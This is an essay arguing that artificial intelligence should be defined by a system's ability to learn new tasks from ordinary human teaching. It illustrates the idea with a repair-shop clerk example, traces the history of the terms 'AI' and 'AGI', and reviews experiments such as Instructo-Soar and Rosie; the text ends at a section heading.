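# Defining artificial intelligence by learning from unstructured instruction, and how the definition decides whether AI has arrived

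## Three ways to say what artificial intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is today's usual name for a machine with the broad, flexible abilities of a human mind, which the founders of the field simply called "artificial intelligence". In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and people disagreed on whether the model meant that AGI had arrived. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed it had. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

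Some of that disagreement is about what Astra can do, but much of it is about what "AGI" means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by pointing out that Brockman gave no definition or test, and neither did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who made the same claim. At least three definitions are in use, and a single ordinary job is enough to show how they differ.

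### A clerk in a repair shop

The owner of a shop that repairs washing machines and vacuum cleaners might wonder whether a machine could be intelligent in the way her clerk is. The clerk takes in broken appliances, writes a ticket for each one, decides whether to have it repaired in the shop or sent back to the manufacturer, and tells the customer what to expect.

She could test the machine by giving it and the clerk 200 old tickets whose right answers she knows, then comparing their scores. Under the task definition, a system is AI if it performs a stated range of tasks as well as people do. The machine would meet this definition if it did as well as the clerk on the tickets and as well as other people on a long list of other jobs. OpenAI's charter has a demanding version of this definition, in which AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable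 work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

The task definition is attractive because anyone can apply it without knowing how the machine works. But somebody has to choose the tasks. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The score on the 200 tickets also doesn't show where the skill came from. It would look the same even if a developer had spent a year fitting the machine to this one shop.

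Now suppose that the machine has never dealt with a repair ticket. The owner spends twenty minutes explaining the counter to it, as she did with the clerk on his first morning, getting interrupted and forgetting things, and then it does the job. Cases like this motivate the instruction definition, under which a system is AI if it can learn a wide range of new tasks from the ordinary teaching a person would get. Here the change matters more than the final score. If the machine sorts 60 out of 100 unfamiliar tickets correctly before the talk and 90 after it, the difference, which we can call the instruction gain, is 30 points. A machine that sorted 90 correctly both times would pass the owner's test but show no sign of having learned from her, perhaps because it already knew the trade. To find out whether it can learn from her, she would have to pick a job it doesn't know.

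Stanford HAI's short glossary, *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2023), partly takes this approach. It offers the ability "to learn and perform a range of techniques" as a possible definition of intelligence, and it does not count a fully pre-programmed factory robot as intelligent, however accurate the robot is. It does not specify what kind of teaching the learner should be able to use.

Suppose the machine also goes through ten years of tickets and recordings of the appliances running, and finds that a certain rattle at the start of the spin cycle comes a few weeks before a bearing fails, which neither repairers nor the manufacturer knew. By the knowledge definition, a system is AI if it can produce knowledge or explanations that nobody had before. OpenAI's internal roadmap to AGI has a similar milestone as the fourth of its five levels, which R&D World's *Decades before OpenAI conceived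 of AI "innovators"* quotes as "Innovators: AI that can aid in invention". This is a much lower bar, because a system can aid an invention without making one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants AI chiefly for the sake of science, but he doesn't define AGI by discovery. In Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he describes it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain.

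A system can easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A program that only listens to bearings might well discover the rattle, but it could not run the shop counter. The clerk has discovered nothing about washing machines and probably never will, yet nobody doubts his intelligence because of that. This is a problem for the knowledge definition, at least when applied to one system at a time. The task and instruction definitions are vague because both use the phrase "a range of" without specifying how wide the range must be, though one shop counter is plainly too little.

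### Structured and unstructured instruction

The instruction definition depends on a distinction between two ways of telling a machine what to do. Take one of the owner's rules, as she would put it at the counter: "If it's under warranty it goes back to the maker, unless it's a quick job." A programmer who wants a conventional program to follow that rule has to write something like this:

```
if ticket.under_warranty and ticket.repair_minutes > 15:
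    send_to_maker(ticket)
else:
    send_to_bench(ticket)
```

That is structured instruction. Before writing it, the programmer had to decide that "quick" means fifteen minutes or less, that a warranty is either valid or not, and that someone will have estimated the repair time before the ticket reaches this point.

Source code is only one structured form. The owner could supply labelled examples, say 5,000 old tickets, each marked "maker" or "bench", and let a learning program find the pattern. She could have someone write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. It might give one point for every ticket sent to the right place and subtract five whenever the shop pays for a repair the manufacturer owed. The program then tries different actions and keeps those that score well. Or she could have someone describe the process in a formal language, like the rules of a board game, with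 every state a ticket can be in, every permitted move and the condition that ends play. In all of these, a person does the interpreting in advance and gives the machine the result.

Unstructured instruction is teaching in ordinary language (talk, manuals, corrections) that has gaps and assumes common sense. When the owner explained her rule, she didn't say whether a job is quick if the repair takes five minutes but opening the casing takes an hour, or what to do if the warranty ran out yesterday or the customer admits to having dropped the appliance. The clerk fills in what he can from what he knows about shops, warranties and customers, and asks about the rest. The next day she looks over his shoulder and says, "Not the pumps, they always want those back." He has to work out that "they" are the manufacturers, that "those" are appliances under warranty with a faulty pump, and that the exception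 for quick jobs doesn't apply to them.

The line between structured and unstructured instruction is not sharp. A repair manual can be as exact as code on one page, with part numbers and torque settings, and conversational on the next. An engineer who spends a week rewriting a machine's instructions until they have no gaps has done a programmer's work, even if the instructions are in English. So to judge whether a machine has learned from ordinary teaching, we need to know whether the machine or a person filled the gaps, as well as whether the teaching was in words.

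For most of the field's history, researchers instructed their machines in structured forms. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* describes decades of brittle systems built on formal logic, hand-coded rules and expert systems (programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules). In the 1980s, it says, scientists introduced statistical methods and began to train models. Stanford HAI draws a similar contrast between software agents that people program with knowledge, such as how to play chess, and agents that learn. Training spared programmers from writing the rules, but people still had to supply the examples and say which answers were right.

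### What a language model is

Astra is a large language model. The core of such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights are set during training, when a computer has the model predict each next word in an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that next-word prediction is a specific task like any other, but a special one, because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. For example, someone guessing how the sentence "The drum won't drain, so check the..." continues will do better with some idea of what is inside a washing machine. After training a model to predict words, developers usually train it further on sample conversations and with reward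 functions. Fried writes that OpenAI told reporters it had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which such models run, to train Astra.

All of this is structured instruction, even though the text is full of manuals and conversation, because the training procedure has a right answer or a score at every step. A language model does not acquire its general abilities the way a clerk does. The instruction definition applies after training, to what the finished model can learn when its owner talks to it.

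The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so everything particular to the shop has to reach it through its input, the text or images it receives before producing an answer. If the owner types in her twenty minutes of explanation and the model then sorts tickets accordingly, that is in-context learning, which means using information in the current input to do something new without changing the weights. The model doesn't retain what it learned this way once the input is gone. The owner could instead pay for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of material, such as her 5,000 labelled tickets. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last, but somebody has to prepare the material first.

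Neither method quite matches the clerk, who hears the remark about pumps once, in ordinary words, and still remembers it in the spring, together with everything he has since built on it. Researchers call this continual learning, which means keeping and building on what one learns in use, across tasks and over time. It is not obvious that the instruction definition should require it, because a man who forgot every lesson overnight would be a poor clerk but hardly unintelligent.

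Ordinary software called the harness connects the model to the shop. It feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions, such as printing a ticket. It can also save the owner's remark about pumps to a file and add it to the model's input every morning. From the model's behavior alone, she could not easily distinguish this from a change in its weights.

A harness can have a large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it under the standard harness, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent under a harness that retained it. The model was the same in both runs, as Business Standard notes. Any claim about what a model can learn is therefore partly about the software around it.

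### How "AI" came to need a second name

The Oxford English Dictionary's first recorded use of "artificial intelligence" is in a grant application from the summer of 1955, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. John McCarthy and three colleagues were applying for money to run a two-month study at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

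The roboticist Rodney Brooks found no description of human intelligence in the proposal and no fanfare about the new term, which others quickly adopted without formally defining it (*The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, 2018). The proposal's topics were getting computers to use human language, form concepts and abstractions, improve themselves, and think creatively. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon added chess and proving theorems. Advocates of the task, instruction and knowledge definitions could each find a precursor to their definition among these topics.

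Researchers took up narrow problems early, partly for practical reasons. In the 1960s, giving a computer a picture meant photographing the scene on film, making a print, fixing it to a rotating drum and reading off the brightness point by point. Researchers therefore turned to games, algebra and simulated worlds of toy blocks, where a machine needed hardly any senses. Over time the field split into planning, computer vision, expert systems and many other specialities, groups of researchers founded their own journals and conferences, and a program that did one thing well could count as AI.

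Researchers disagree about whether the field had thereby given up its first aim. The computer scientist Pei Wang complained in 2006 that the mainstream was working on domain-specific problems when it should have been working on general-purpose systems (Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Wang, Hammer and Johansson (lecture slides, 2022, in *Artificial General Intelligence*) say that most people turned to specific problems and functions because building a mind-like computer turned out to be very hard. Brooks says instead that general intelligence was the goal all along, and that people worked in toy worlds because their tools let them make progress there.

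People who felt that AI research had slipped from its original aim wanted a name for that aim. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause trouble. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Peter Voss, in an interview with Intel, remembers choosing the term jointly with Goertzel and Legg, and says all three wanted to pursue "the original dream of AI".

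The inventor Ray Kurzweil used an existing alternative, "strong AI", and paired it with "narrow AI" for systems built to do one thing. Goertzel disliked "strong AI" because the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Wang at first disliked "AGI". In Emerj's *Putting the horse before the cart*, he says that AI "should be general by definition", so he considered the extra word redundant. He accepted the term when he saw that most of the field no longer used "AI" that way.

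Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before any of them, in 1997. Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and he was worried about an arms race. The paper's definition covers machines that roughly match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could replace people at almost every stage of industrial or military work that requires a human mind. They need not be conscious. This is mostly a task definition, and a military one, though the word "acquire" implies some learning. Gubrud also noted that people could copy such a machine without having to educate each copy for twenty years.

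The meaning of "AGI" has shifted too. Musser reports that many people now use it for something superhuman, although ability and generality are separate questions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers, still doesn't apply the term to existing models, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. Both arguments are about learning, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider how far a model gets beyond its training, while Bach considers how much training it needed.

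## The case for defining AI by what it can be taught

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. At the end of the paper, he suggested that it might be easier to program a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult's. The idea of a machine that people teach is therefore older than the name "artificial intelligence". For a long time it was a proposal for how to build an intelligent machine, and people only later used it to define what counts as one.

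### Teaching as a shortcut

Turing proposed teaching a machine partly because programming it by hand would take so much labour. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

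Turing reasoned that an adult's mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experiences. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank pages, and would therefore be fairly easy to imitate in a program. Educating the machine would then take about as much work as educating a child. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again.

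Turing also saw that the teacher would need something like language. He had taught a machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he didn't consider the experiment a real success. He pointed out that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 2^20 possibilities, or about a million. Picking out one string of ten words from a vocabulary of a thousand takes about a hundred answers, because there are 1,000^10, or 10^30, such strings. (A sentence takes fewer, because most of the strings are nonsense.) Turing said that a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. So he wanted "unemotional" channels too, through which the teacher could give orders in some language.

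Nine years later, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program designed to improve when people simply made statements to it. Some programs could already learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted how much weight it gave to various features of a position. But no program built or proposed by then could have discovered a principle of play as abstract as the "opposition" in checkers. McCarthy thought that a machine could probably discover an abstraction only if it could represent it fairly simply. He based his plan on the idea that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it".

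McCarthy's target is close to the instruction definition. Someone should be able to tell the program to make a specific improvement while knowing no more about its inner workings than a teacher has to know about a pupil's. McCarthy noticed that we program computers mostly with commands, but instruct people mostly by describing the situation and adding a few commands about what we want. If the owner of the repair shop tells her clerk, "That maker pays for pumps now," the clerk can work out that the appliance goes back, that the customer owes nothing and that he should leave the casing shut. A conventional program would need a separate command for each of these. The order of descriptions also matters less than the order of commands, which makes it easier to add afterthoughts.

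However, the Advice Taker was to receive all this in a formal language, probably a version of predicate calculus, the standard notation of logic, so somebody would still have had to translate the owner's instructions. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel raised another difficulty in the discussion that followed McCarthy's paper. McCarthy's example was a person at a desk who has to get to the airport, and the program was supposed to deduce that he should walk to his car. Bar-Hillel objected that this doesn't follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, or he might cancel the flight. He said the decisive question was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy replied that he had deliberately kept the example simple, that it already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity later. Bar-Hillel seems to have had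 the stronger argument, given how brittle the logic-based systems of the following decades turned out to be. Ordinary teaching leaves out most of what the pupil needs, so it works only on a pupil who already has a good sense of what is relevant.

### From a method to a criterion

Turing wanted a machine that would do well at the imitation game, and McCarthy's ultimate objective was programs that learn from experience as effectively as people do, but neither defined intelligence as the ability to learn from a teacher.

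Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, came closer in 2005 but kept two ideas apart. One was his "employment test", a task definition that Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces at length. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people do. Nilsson gave a sample from an American list of job classifications, including dishwasher, paralegal, marriage counsellor and small engine repairer. His other idea was about how to build such programs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as arguing against special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs. He wasn't certain that this was the right route. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he lists educating childlike programs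 as one of six things AI had tried, and says that we'll have to wait and see which will succeed.

Adams and colleagues, including Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, made educability a requirement. The first item on their list for an AGI architecture is that no one has to reprogram the agent for new tasks. The agent may change a great deal over its life, but it has to make the changes itself. Their example of failure was Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To adapt Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it, and people would have had to score the relevant data. The group compared this to performing brain surgery on a person for every new kind of task.

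Goertzel's own version is the robot college student. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes it. Goertzel would say that we had created AGI once a robot could enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. The classes are important because a system that sat only the exams might pass on what it knew before term began. Adams and colleagues describe a school version that partly deals with this problem. A virtual student starts from a few basic concepts and has to solve a textbook's problems, from easy to hard, using the techniques the book teaches.

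The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, another member of the group, was unusually clear that such a machine would not have to be particularly creative. His undated posts for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, were probably written in 2009 or 2010, when he was its president according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In one of them, *AI: how close are we?*, he suggests that the range of things people can do, done as flexibly as people do them and "learned the way humans learn them", is as reasonable a definition of intelligence as any. He adds that a machine would be well into the useful range even if it learned only by imitation or from a teacher and never did anything particularly creative. He calls this the lowest level of AI. He admits that it would have a "glass ceiling" over what it could learn, but says that quite a few people do too. The physicist David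 Deutsch, who identifies intelligence with creating new explanations, would not count such a machine as intelligent.

Hall didn't apply his own standard consistently. In Foresight Institute's *AI: Summing up*, he thought engineers could already build the equal of a "dull but functional human", but that machine would need additional programming for every new task, so the instruction definition would exclude it. He ranked learning by imitation one step higher. He guessed that engineers could already make a machine that watched someone sweep a room and then repeated roughly the same strokes there. He wanted one that could watch a lot of sweeping, with no built-in knowledge of it, and work out how to sweep a room it had never seen. He put the chance of AIs that could learn something from imitation and "careful verbal coaching" by 2020 at 50 per cent or more, but he did not expect one by then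 that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia. Developers built language models in roughly the opposite order, training them on text first and coaching them afterwards.

The most recent proposal is a test that the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with a web browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, because developers tend to tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

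Ng's test has nearly everything the instruction definition needs, but he grades the final performance. A machine that already knew call-centre work could learn nothing from the training and still pass. Grading performance fits Ng's own definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers supply an argument that none of them sets out in full:

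1. With enough effort, engineers can program a machine to do almost any well-specified task.
2. So when a machine does such a task well, this may show only how good the engineers are.
3. Human jobs are not a fixed set of well-specified tasks. They are open-ended and they keep changing.
4. A machine that needs engineers for each new task will go on needing them, while one that learns from ordinary teaching won't.
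5. So the thing to look for in a machine is the ability to learn new tasks from ordinary teaching.

In a Foresight Institute post, Hall says the first step has been observed in some cases and is reasonably likely in general. By "well-specified" he means that programmers can lay out all the task's concepts in advance. The history of chess supports him. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and two colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", and that in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it couldn't apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Newell and his colleagues had allowed for this, writing that there might be a trick that was to human thinking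 what the wheel is to the leg. MIRI's more recent example is the self-driving car. Someone in the 1960s might have taken one as proof of general intelligence, but Google made its cars drive themselves partly by first mapping almost every road in the country with high precision.

The second step needs the word "may". Alex Kilpatrick, a reader of Hall's posts, made the stronger claim that AI programs "represent the intelligence of their creators, not the programs". Hall agreed that this described most of the AI of the day, but made an exception for the early work on general learning machines. The step also needs adjusting for language models, since nobody writes ticket-sorting rules into them. The equivalent today would be a developer fine-tuning a model on labelled repair tickets.

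Hall argues for the third step on the grounds that people constantly learn new concepts, including between one and ten new words a day throughout their lives, and that their old concepts keep splitting and merging. Laird, Gluck and colleagues (2017) add in *Interactive Task Learning* that nobody can program in advance all the tasks users will think of, and that billions of users are not going to learn a programming language. Nilsson met the same difficulty in his own test, because many jobs on any list will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. So he changed the criterion to whether we can automate jobs, regardless of whether anyone does.

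Another reason to prefer learning to a list of skills comes from MIRI's discussion of Nilsson. Suppose we required a machine to pass a vocational exam for every important job. MIRI calls this standard a bit unfair, because it doubts that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. If so, defining intelligence by such a list would exclude all of us. But a lawyer who can't fit a boiler could learn to if somebody showed her, and the same goes for many other jobs she will never hold.

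The last step is the weakest. If jobs keep changing, a machine has to keep learning, but it doesn't follow that it has to learn from a teacher. It might work out the new job by trial and error. McCarthy later insisted on something similar in his slides on human-level AI, where such an agent must not depend on a human to revise its concepts when it meets new problems. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complains that many researchers had redefined AI by leaving to people parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. He would presumably have made the same complaint about a machine that could do nothing without being taught.

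The argument shows that performance on known tasks is not enough and that learning matters. The case for learning from teaching is more practical. People pass on most jobs by teaching, and, as Turing saw, a sentence can convey far more information than a reward. Learning from teaching is also easy to observe, because we know when the lesson took place and what was in it.

### Stating the definition carefully

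Laird and colleagues came out of a workshop in 2014 on what they call interactive task learning, in which a person teaches an agent a new task through natural interaction. Some of them had already built small instructable programs. Most research on machine learning, they point out, assumes that the agent already has the goal, the permitted actions and the relevant objects, and studies how it gets better. They wanted to know how an agent learns what the task is in the first place. From their list of what an ideal learner should do, together with the earlier proposals, we can put the instruction definition into a form that someone could test:

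*A system is AI in the full sense if, for most tasks drawn from a wide range, it can take the lesson that a person would get, within a limited budget of teaching, and then handle unseen cases of the task about as well as a person who had the same lesson.*

The system has to stay the same throughout, with the same weights and harness. This alone does not exclude what Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with a simple routine that chooses among them. To exclude it, someone other than the developer should choose the tasks after the system is finished, as Ng's judge does.

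The lesson should be one you could give a person. The teacher needs no special training or knowledge of how the machine works. She makes mistakes, and Laird and colleagues say the learner should be able to cope with them. We also have to consider how much help the learner gets from its environment. Laird and colleagues compare an agent that plays chess on a real board with one that plays on a computer that lists the legal moves at every turn. The second agent can play a legal game by choosing moves from the list at random, and it may learn to play well, but it will never learn the full rules.

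The budget can be measured in minutes, words or corrections. Laird and colleagues want teaching a machine to take about as much effort as teaching a person, partly because human instructors have limited patience. Without a budget, the distinction between structured and unstructured instruction disappears. An owner who corrected the machine on 5,000 tickets would have supplied a labelled data set, even if she phrased her corrections conversationally.

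The test cases must not have appeared in the lesson or in the machine's training. Otherwise the machine could pass from memory.

We can then write the instruction gain, for a given task and a given lesson, as

```
G = A - B

A = score on unseen cases after teaching
B = score on unseen cases before teaching
```

Adams and colleagues included a similar measure among their sample tasks. A robot in a virtual preschool should learn to build a pyramid of blocks faster when spoken instruction is added to imitation and rewards, and any difference in speed must come from the instruction.

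In an invented example, the clerk's counter has four trays (bench, maker, parts supplier and "not worth repairing"), so guessing would put about 25 of every 100 tickets in the right tray. Two machines and a human trainee each sort 100 tickets, listen to the owner for twenty minutes, and then sort 100 different tickets.

| | Before (B) | After (A) | Gain (G) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
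| Machine 1 | 88 | 92 | 4 | 33% |
| Machine 2 | 35 | 80 | 45 | 69% |
| Trainee | 40 | 85 | 45 | 75% |

If the owner wants a machine for this counter tomorrow, she should take Machine 1, which makes fewer than half as many mistakes as Machine 2. But Machine 1 has shown almost no sign of learning from her. Its scores on two separate batches of 100 tickets would often differ by about four points through luck in the draw alone.

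A machine that starts at 88 can gain at most 12 points, so comparing raw gains may be unfair. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each machine's gain by the most it could have gained, which gives 4 out of 12 for Machine 1 and 45 out of 65 for Machine 2. Machine 2 still comes out ahead, but Machine 1's gain is so small that its figure could easily have been zero or two-thirds. Only a test on a less familiar job would settle the comparison.

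The definition also compares the machine's score after teaching with that of a person who had the same lesson, because gain alone isn't sufficient. A machine that went from 0 to 30 would have learned something, but not enough to be trusted alone with customers. In the example, Machine 2 comes within five points of the trainee, but only on one job, and the definition requires a wide range of jobs.

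### Objections

A sceptic might say that a language model's improvement after teaching comes entirely from its prior training. The model has been trained on a vast amount of text about shops, warranties and pumps, so perhaps the owner's talk only selects among habits it already has. The score before teaching doesn't fully rule this out. If a machine has learned the trade thoroughly in training but hasn't been told what the four trays are for, it will do badly before the talk and very well after a single sentence about the trays. Most of that large gain would reflect old knowledge.

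Part of the reply is that people also use what they already know when they are taught. The trainee has been familiar with shops and customers for twenty years, and ordinary teaching relies on this. McCarthy listed the use of previous knowledge as the first advantage of instructing by description. Prior training in the particular job would defeat the definition, but the owner can check for it by teaching one copy of the machine that pumps under warranty go to the maker and another copy that they stay in the shop. If both copies send nine pumps in ten to the maker, they are relying on what they already knew, but if each does what it was taught, the lesson made the difference. François Chollet's measure of intelligence goes further and adjusts a system's results for the knowledge and experience it started with.

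I think this reply works less well for whole skills than for rules, because an arbitrary profession is harder to invent than an arbitrary rule about pumps. Laird and colleagues did not expect deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, which is how developers make language models) to be the core method for their problem, because it relies on repeated practice over large sets of data. A language model goes through that practice before its owner teaches it anything. The training is enormously expensive, but if the developer does it once and the owner can then teach the model any number of jobs, no engineer has to modify the model for each one. If the developer has to train the model again for every new trade, the sceptic is right.

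Some skills can't be put into words. The best repairer in the shop can hear that a bearing is failing, but if the clerk asks how, she can only say that it sounds tired. Turing's point about sentences doesn't help here, but people ordinarily learn from more than talk. The repairer would teach the clerk by having him listen to fifty machines. Laird and colleagues want instructors to use gestures, sketches and simple demonstrations as well as language. Adams and colleagues, discussing a robot that has to make coffee in a stranger's house, estimate that a ten-year-old could do it in most homes after a week of being shown and practising.

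The drawback of accepting this is that, for skills of that kind, most of the improvement comes from practice, and the lesson may account for little of it. A model that only reads and writes can't take the lesson at all, so its results are evidence only about jobs that people teach in words. Laird and colleagues ask which tasks suit their approach but don't answer the question.

If crows and babies are intelligent, then intelligence in general can't be the ability to learn from being told, since a crow can work out how to get at food, and a baby learns a great deal in its first year, without following any instructions. The instruction definition avoids this objection because it concerns only AI in the full sense, meaning the broad, human-like kind, and a machine with the abilities of a crow would not be that. Nor does a machine have to hear or see to count as teachable. Turing wrote that the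 case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

Still, babies learn before they have language, and people presumably go on learning that way afterwards. A machine could learn very well from instruction and be very bad at finding things out on its own. Calling such a machine AI in the full sense would be generous, and McCarthy, who wanted programs to take advice first and learn from experience later, would have said the job was half done.

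Finally, the definition sets no threshold, because "most tasks", "a wide range" and "about as well" are all vague. The task definition also needs a threshold, so this is no reason to prefer it. Nilsson dealt with the problem by treating progress as the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably, and we could do the same with the share they can learn. He took his sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. If a machine could learn 900 of them from ordinary teaching, we could report a score of about 60 per cent without deciding whether to call the machine AI.

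The result of comparing a machine with people depends on which people the tester chooses. Ng's pass mark is a skilled professional, while Hall would have accepted someone dull but functional. In our example, the trainee scored 85 after one talk, but a professional with ten years at the counter might score 97. Machine 2 looks respectable beside the trainee and poor beside the professional. Since the definition is about learning, it is fairer to compare the machine with other beginners who have had the same lesson. The tester could teach the job to thirty of them and use their median score as the pass mark. She would still have to decide how many jobs to try, and whether a machine that learns office work easily but can't learn to wash dishes has learned a wide enough range.

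## Experiments in which machines are taught by text

A job that a language model doesn't know is hard to find, because developers train these models on so much of what people have written. An experimenter can invent a job, alter a real one, or look for one that hardly anybody has written about. She also needs to know what raised the model's score, and testing it before and after the lesson is not enough to show that.

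### What to compare the lesson with

Suppose one copy of the machine sorts 85 of 100 tickets correctly after the owner's talk. The experimenter should give the same tickets to several other copies, each of which received something different instead of the talk.

One copy gets the tickets and the names of the four trays, but no instruction. Its score shows how much of the job the machine could already do. It should get the names because otherwise the measured benefit of the lesson would include telling the machine which answers are allowed.

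Another copy of the model gets a talk of the same length on an irrelevant subject, such as how the shop does its accounts. A longer input on any subject can change a model's output, for example by leading the model to write out more steps before it answers. If this copy improves as much as the taught one, the content of the lesson made no difference.

The experimenter gives a third copy only the examples from the owner's explanation, as a list of the tickets she mentioned and where she said each one went. If this copy does as well as the one given the full explanation, it has learned from labelled examples, which is a familiar form of structured instruction.

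The last copy gets instruction that contradicts the model's earlier training, for example that everything under warranty stays on the bench and everything else goes back to the maker. Like the opposite rules about pumps, this shows whether the copy is following the lesson or that training.

If the scores were 40 with no instruction, 41 with the talk on accounts, 78 with the examples and 85 with the full talk, the instruction gain would be 45 points, but the explanations would account for only 7 of them. None of the experiments below includes all these comparisons.

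### Teachable programs before language models

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a program for a robot with an arm in a small world of tables, blocks and buttons. When the teacher told it to push the green button, it replied that the task was new and asked for instructions. The teacher told it to go to the grey table and then move above the button. The program could not yet move above things, so the teacher taught it that step before continuing the lesson on pushing the button. For each instruction, the program tried to construct an explanation of why the step would help, and used the explanation to work out when the step would apply again.

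The teacher could divide up a job however she liked. Huffman and Laird calculated that there are over 100 different sequences of instructions for teaching a procedure of six basic actions. She could also give rules for situations that hadn't come up yet, as real teachers often do. In a record of someone learning to use a flight simulator, 119 of the 508 instructions were of this kind.

Huffman and Laird left out most of the difficulty of language. They treated understanding a sentence as a separate problem and used fairly standard techniques that covered the kinds of sentence they needed. The teacher could give instructions only when the program got stuck and asked for help, so a teacher who saw it doing the wrong thing couldn't interrupt.

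Rosie, a later agent that has run on three kinds of robot, can learn more than forty simple games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, and errands such as fetching an object. Laird, Mohan and colleagues explain in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that Rosie starts a conversation whenever it meets a new word. If the teacher asks for the red block and Rosie doesn't know "red", it asks her to show it some red things. Its programmers supplied only a few basic actions, some spatial relations and the fact that objects have a colour, size and shape.

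There is therefore little doubt that Rosie learned tic-tac-toe from its teacher, whereas the game appears many times in any language model's training data. But the teacher has to use a restricted form of English, and does a little of the programmer's work in finding out which sentences Rosie accepts. Rosie's designers also keep its surroundings so orderly that it never has to reason about whether it has seen something correctly.

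Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011) gave a program the manual of the strategy game *Civilization II*, which was written for human players. The program learned which parts of the manual were useful by playing the game and using its score as feedback, and it won more often with the manual than without it. It could not have learned to use the manual without the score, and it learned only one game.

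Language models let teachers phrase instructions freely, but it was no longer obvious that the phrasing mattered. Webson and Pavlick (2022) gave models a few solved examples of a task along with a written prompt that described the task well, was irrelevant, or was misleading. The models learned just as quickly with many of the bad prompts as with the good ones, so they must have been learning the task from the examples. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, and I don't expect the result to hold in the same form for today's models. It still shows why a good score after instruction is weak evidence that a model learned from the instruction, unless someone has also tested the model with bad instructions.

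### Learning a language from one book

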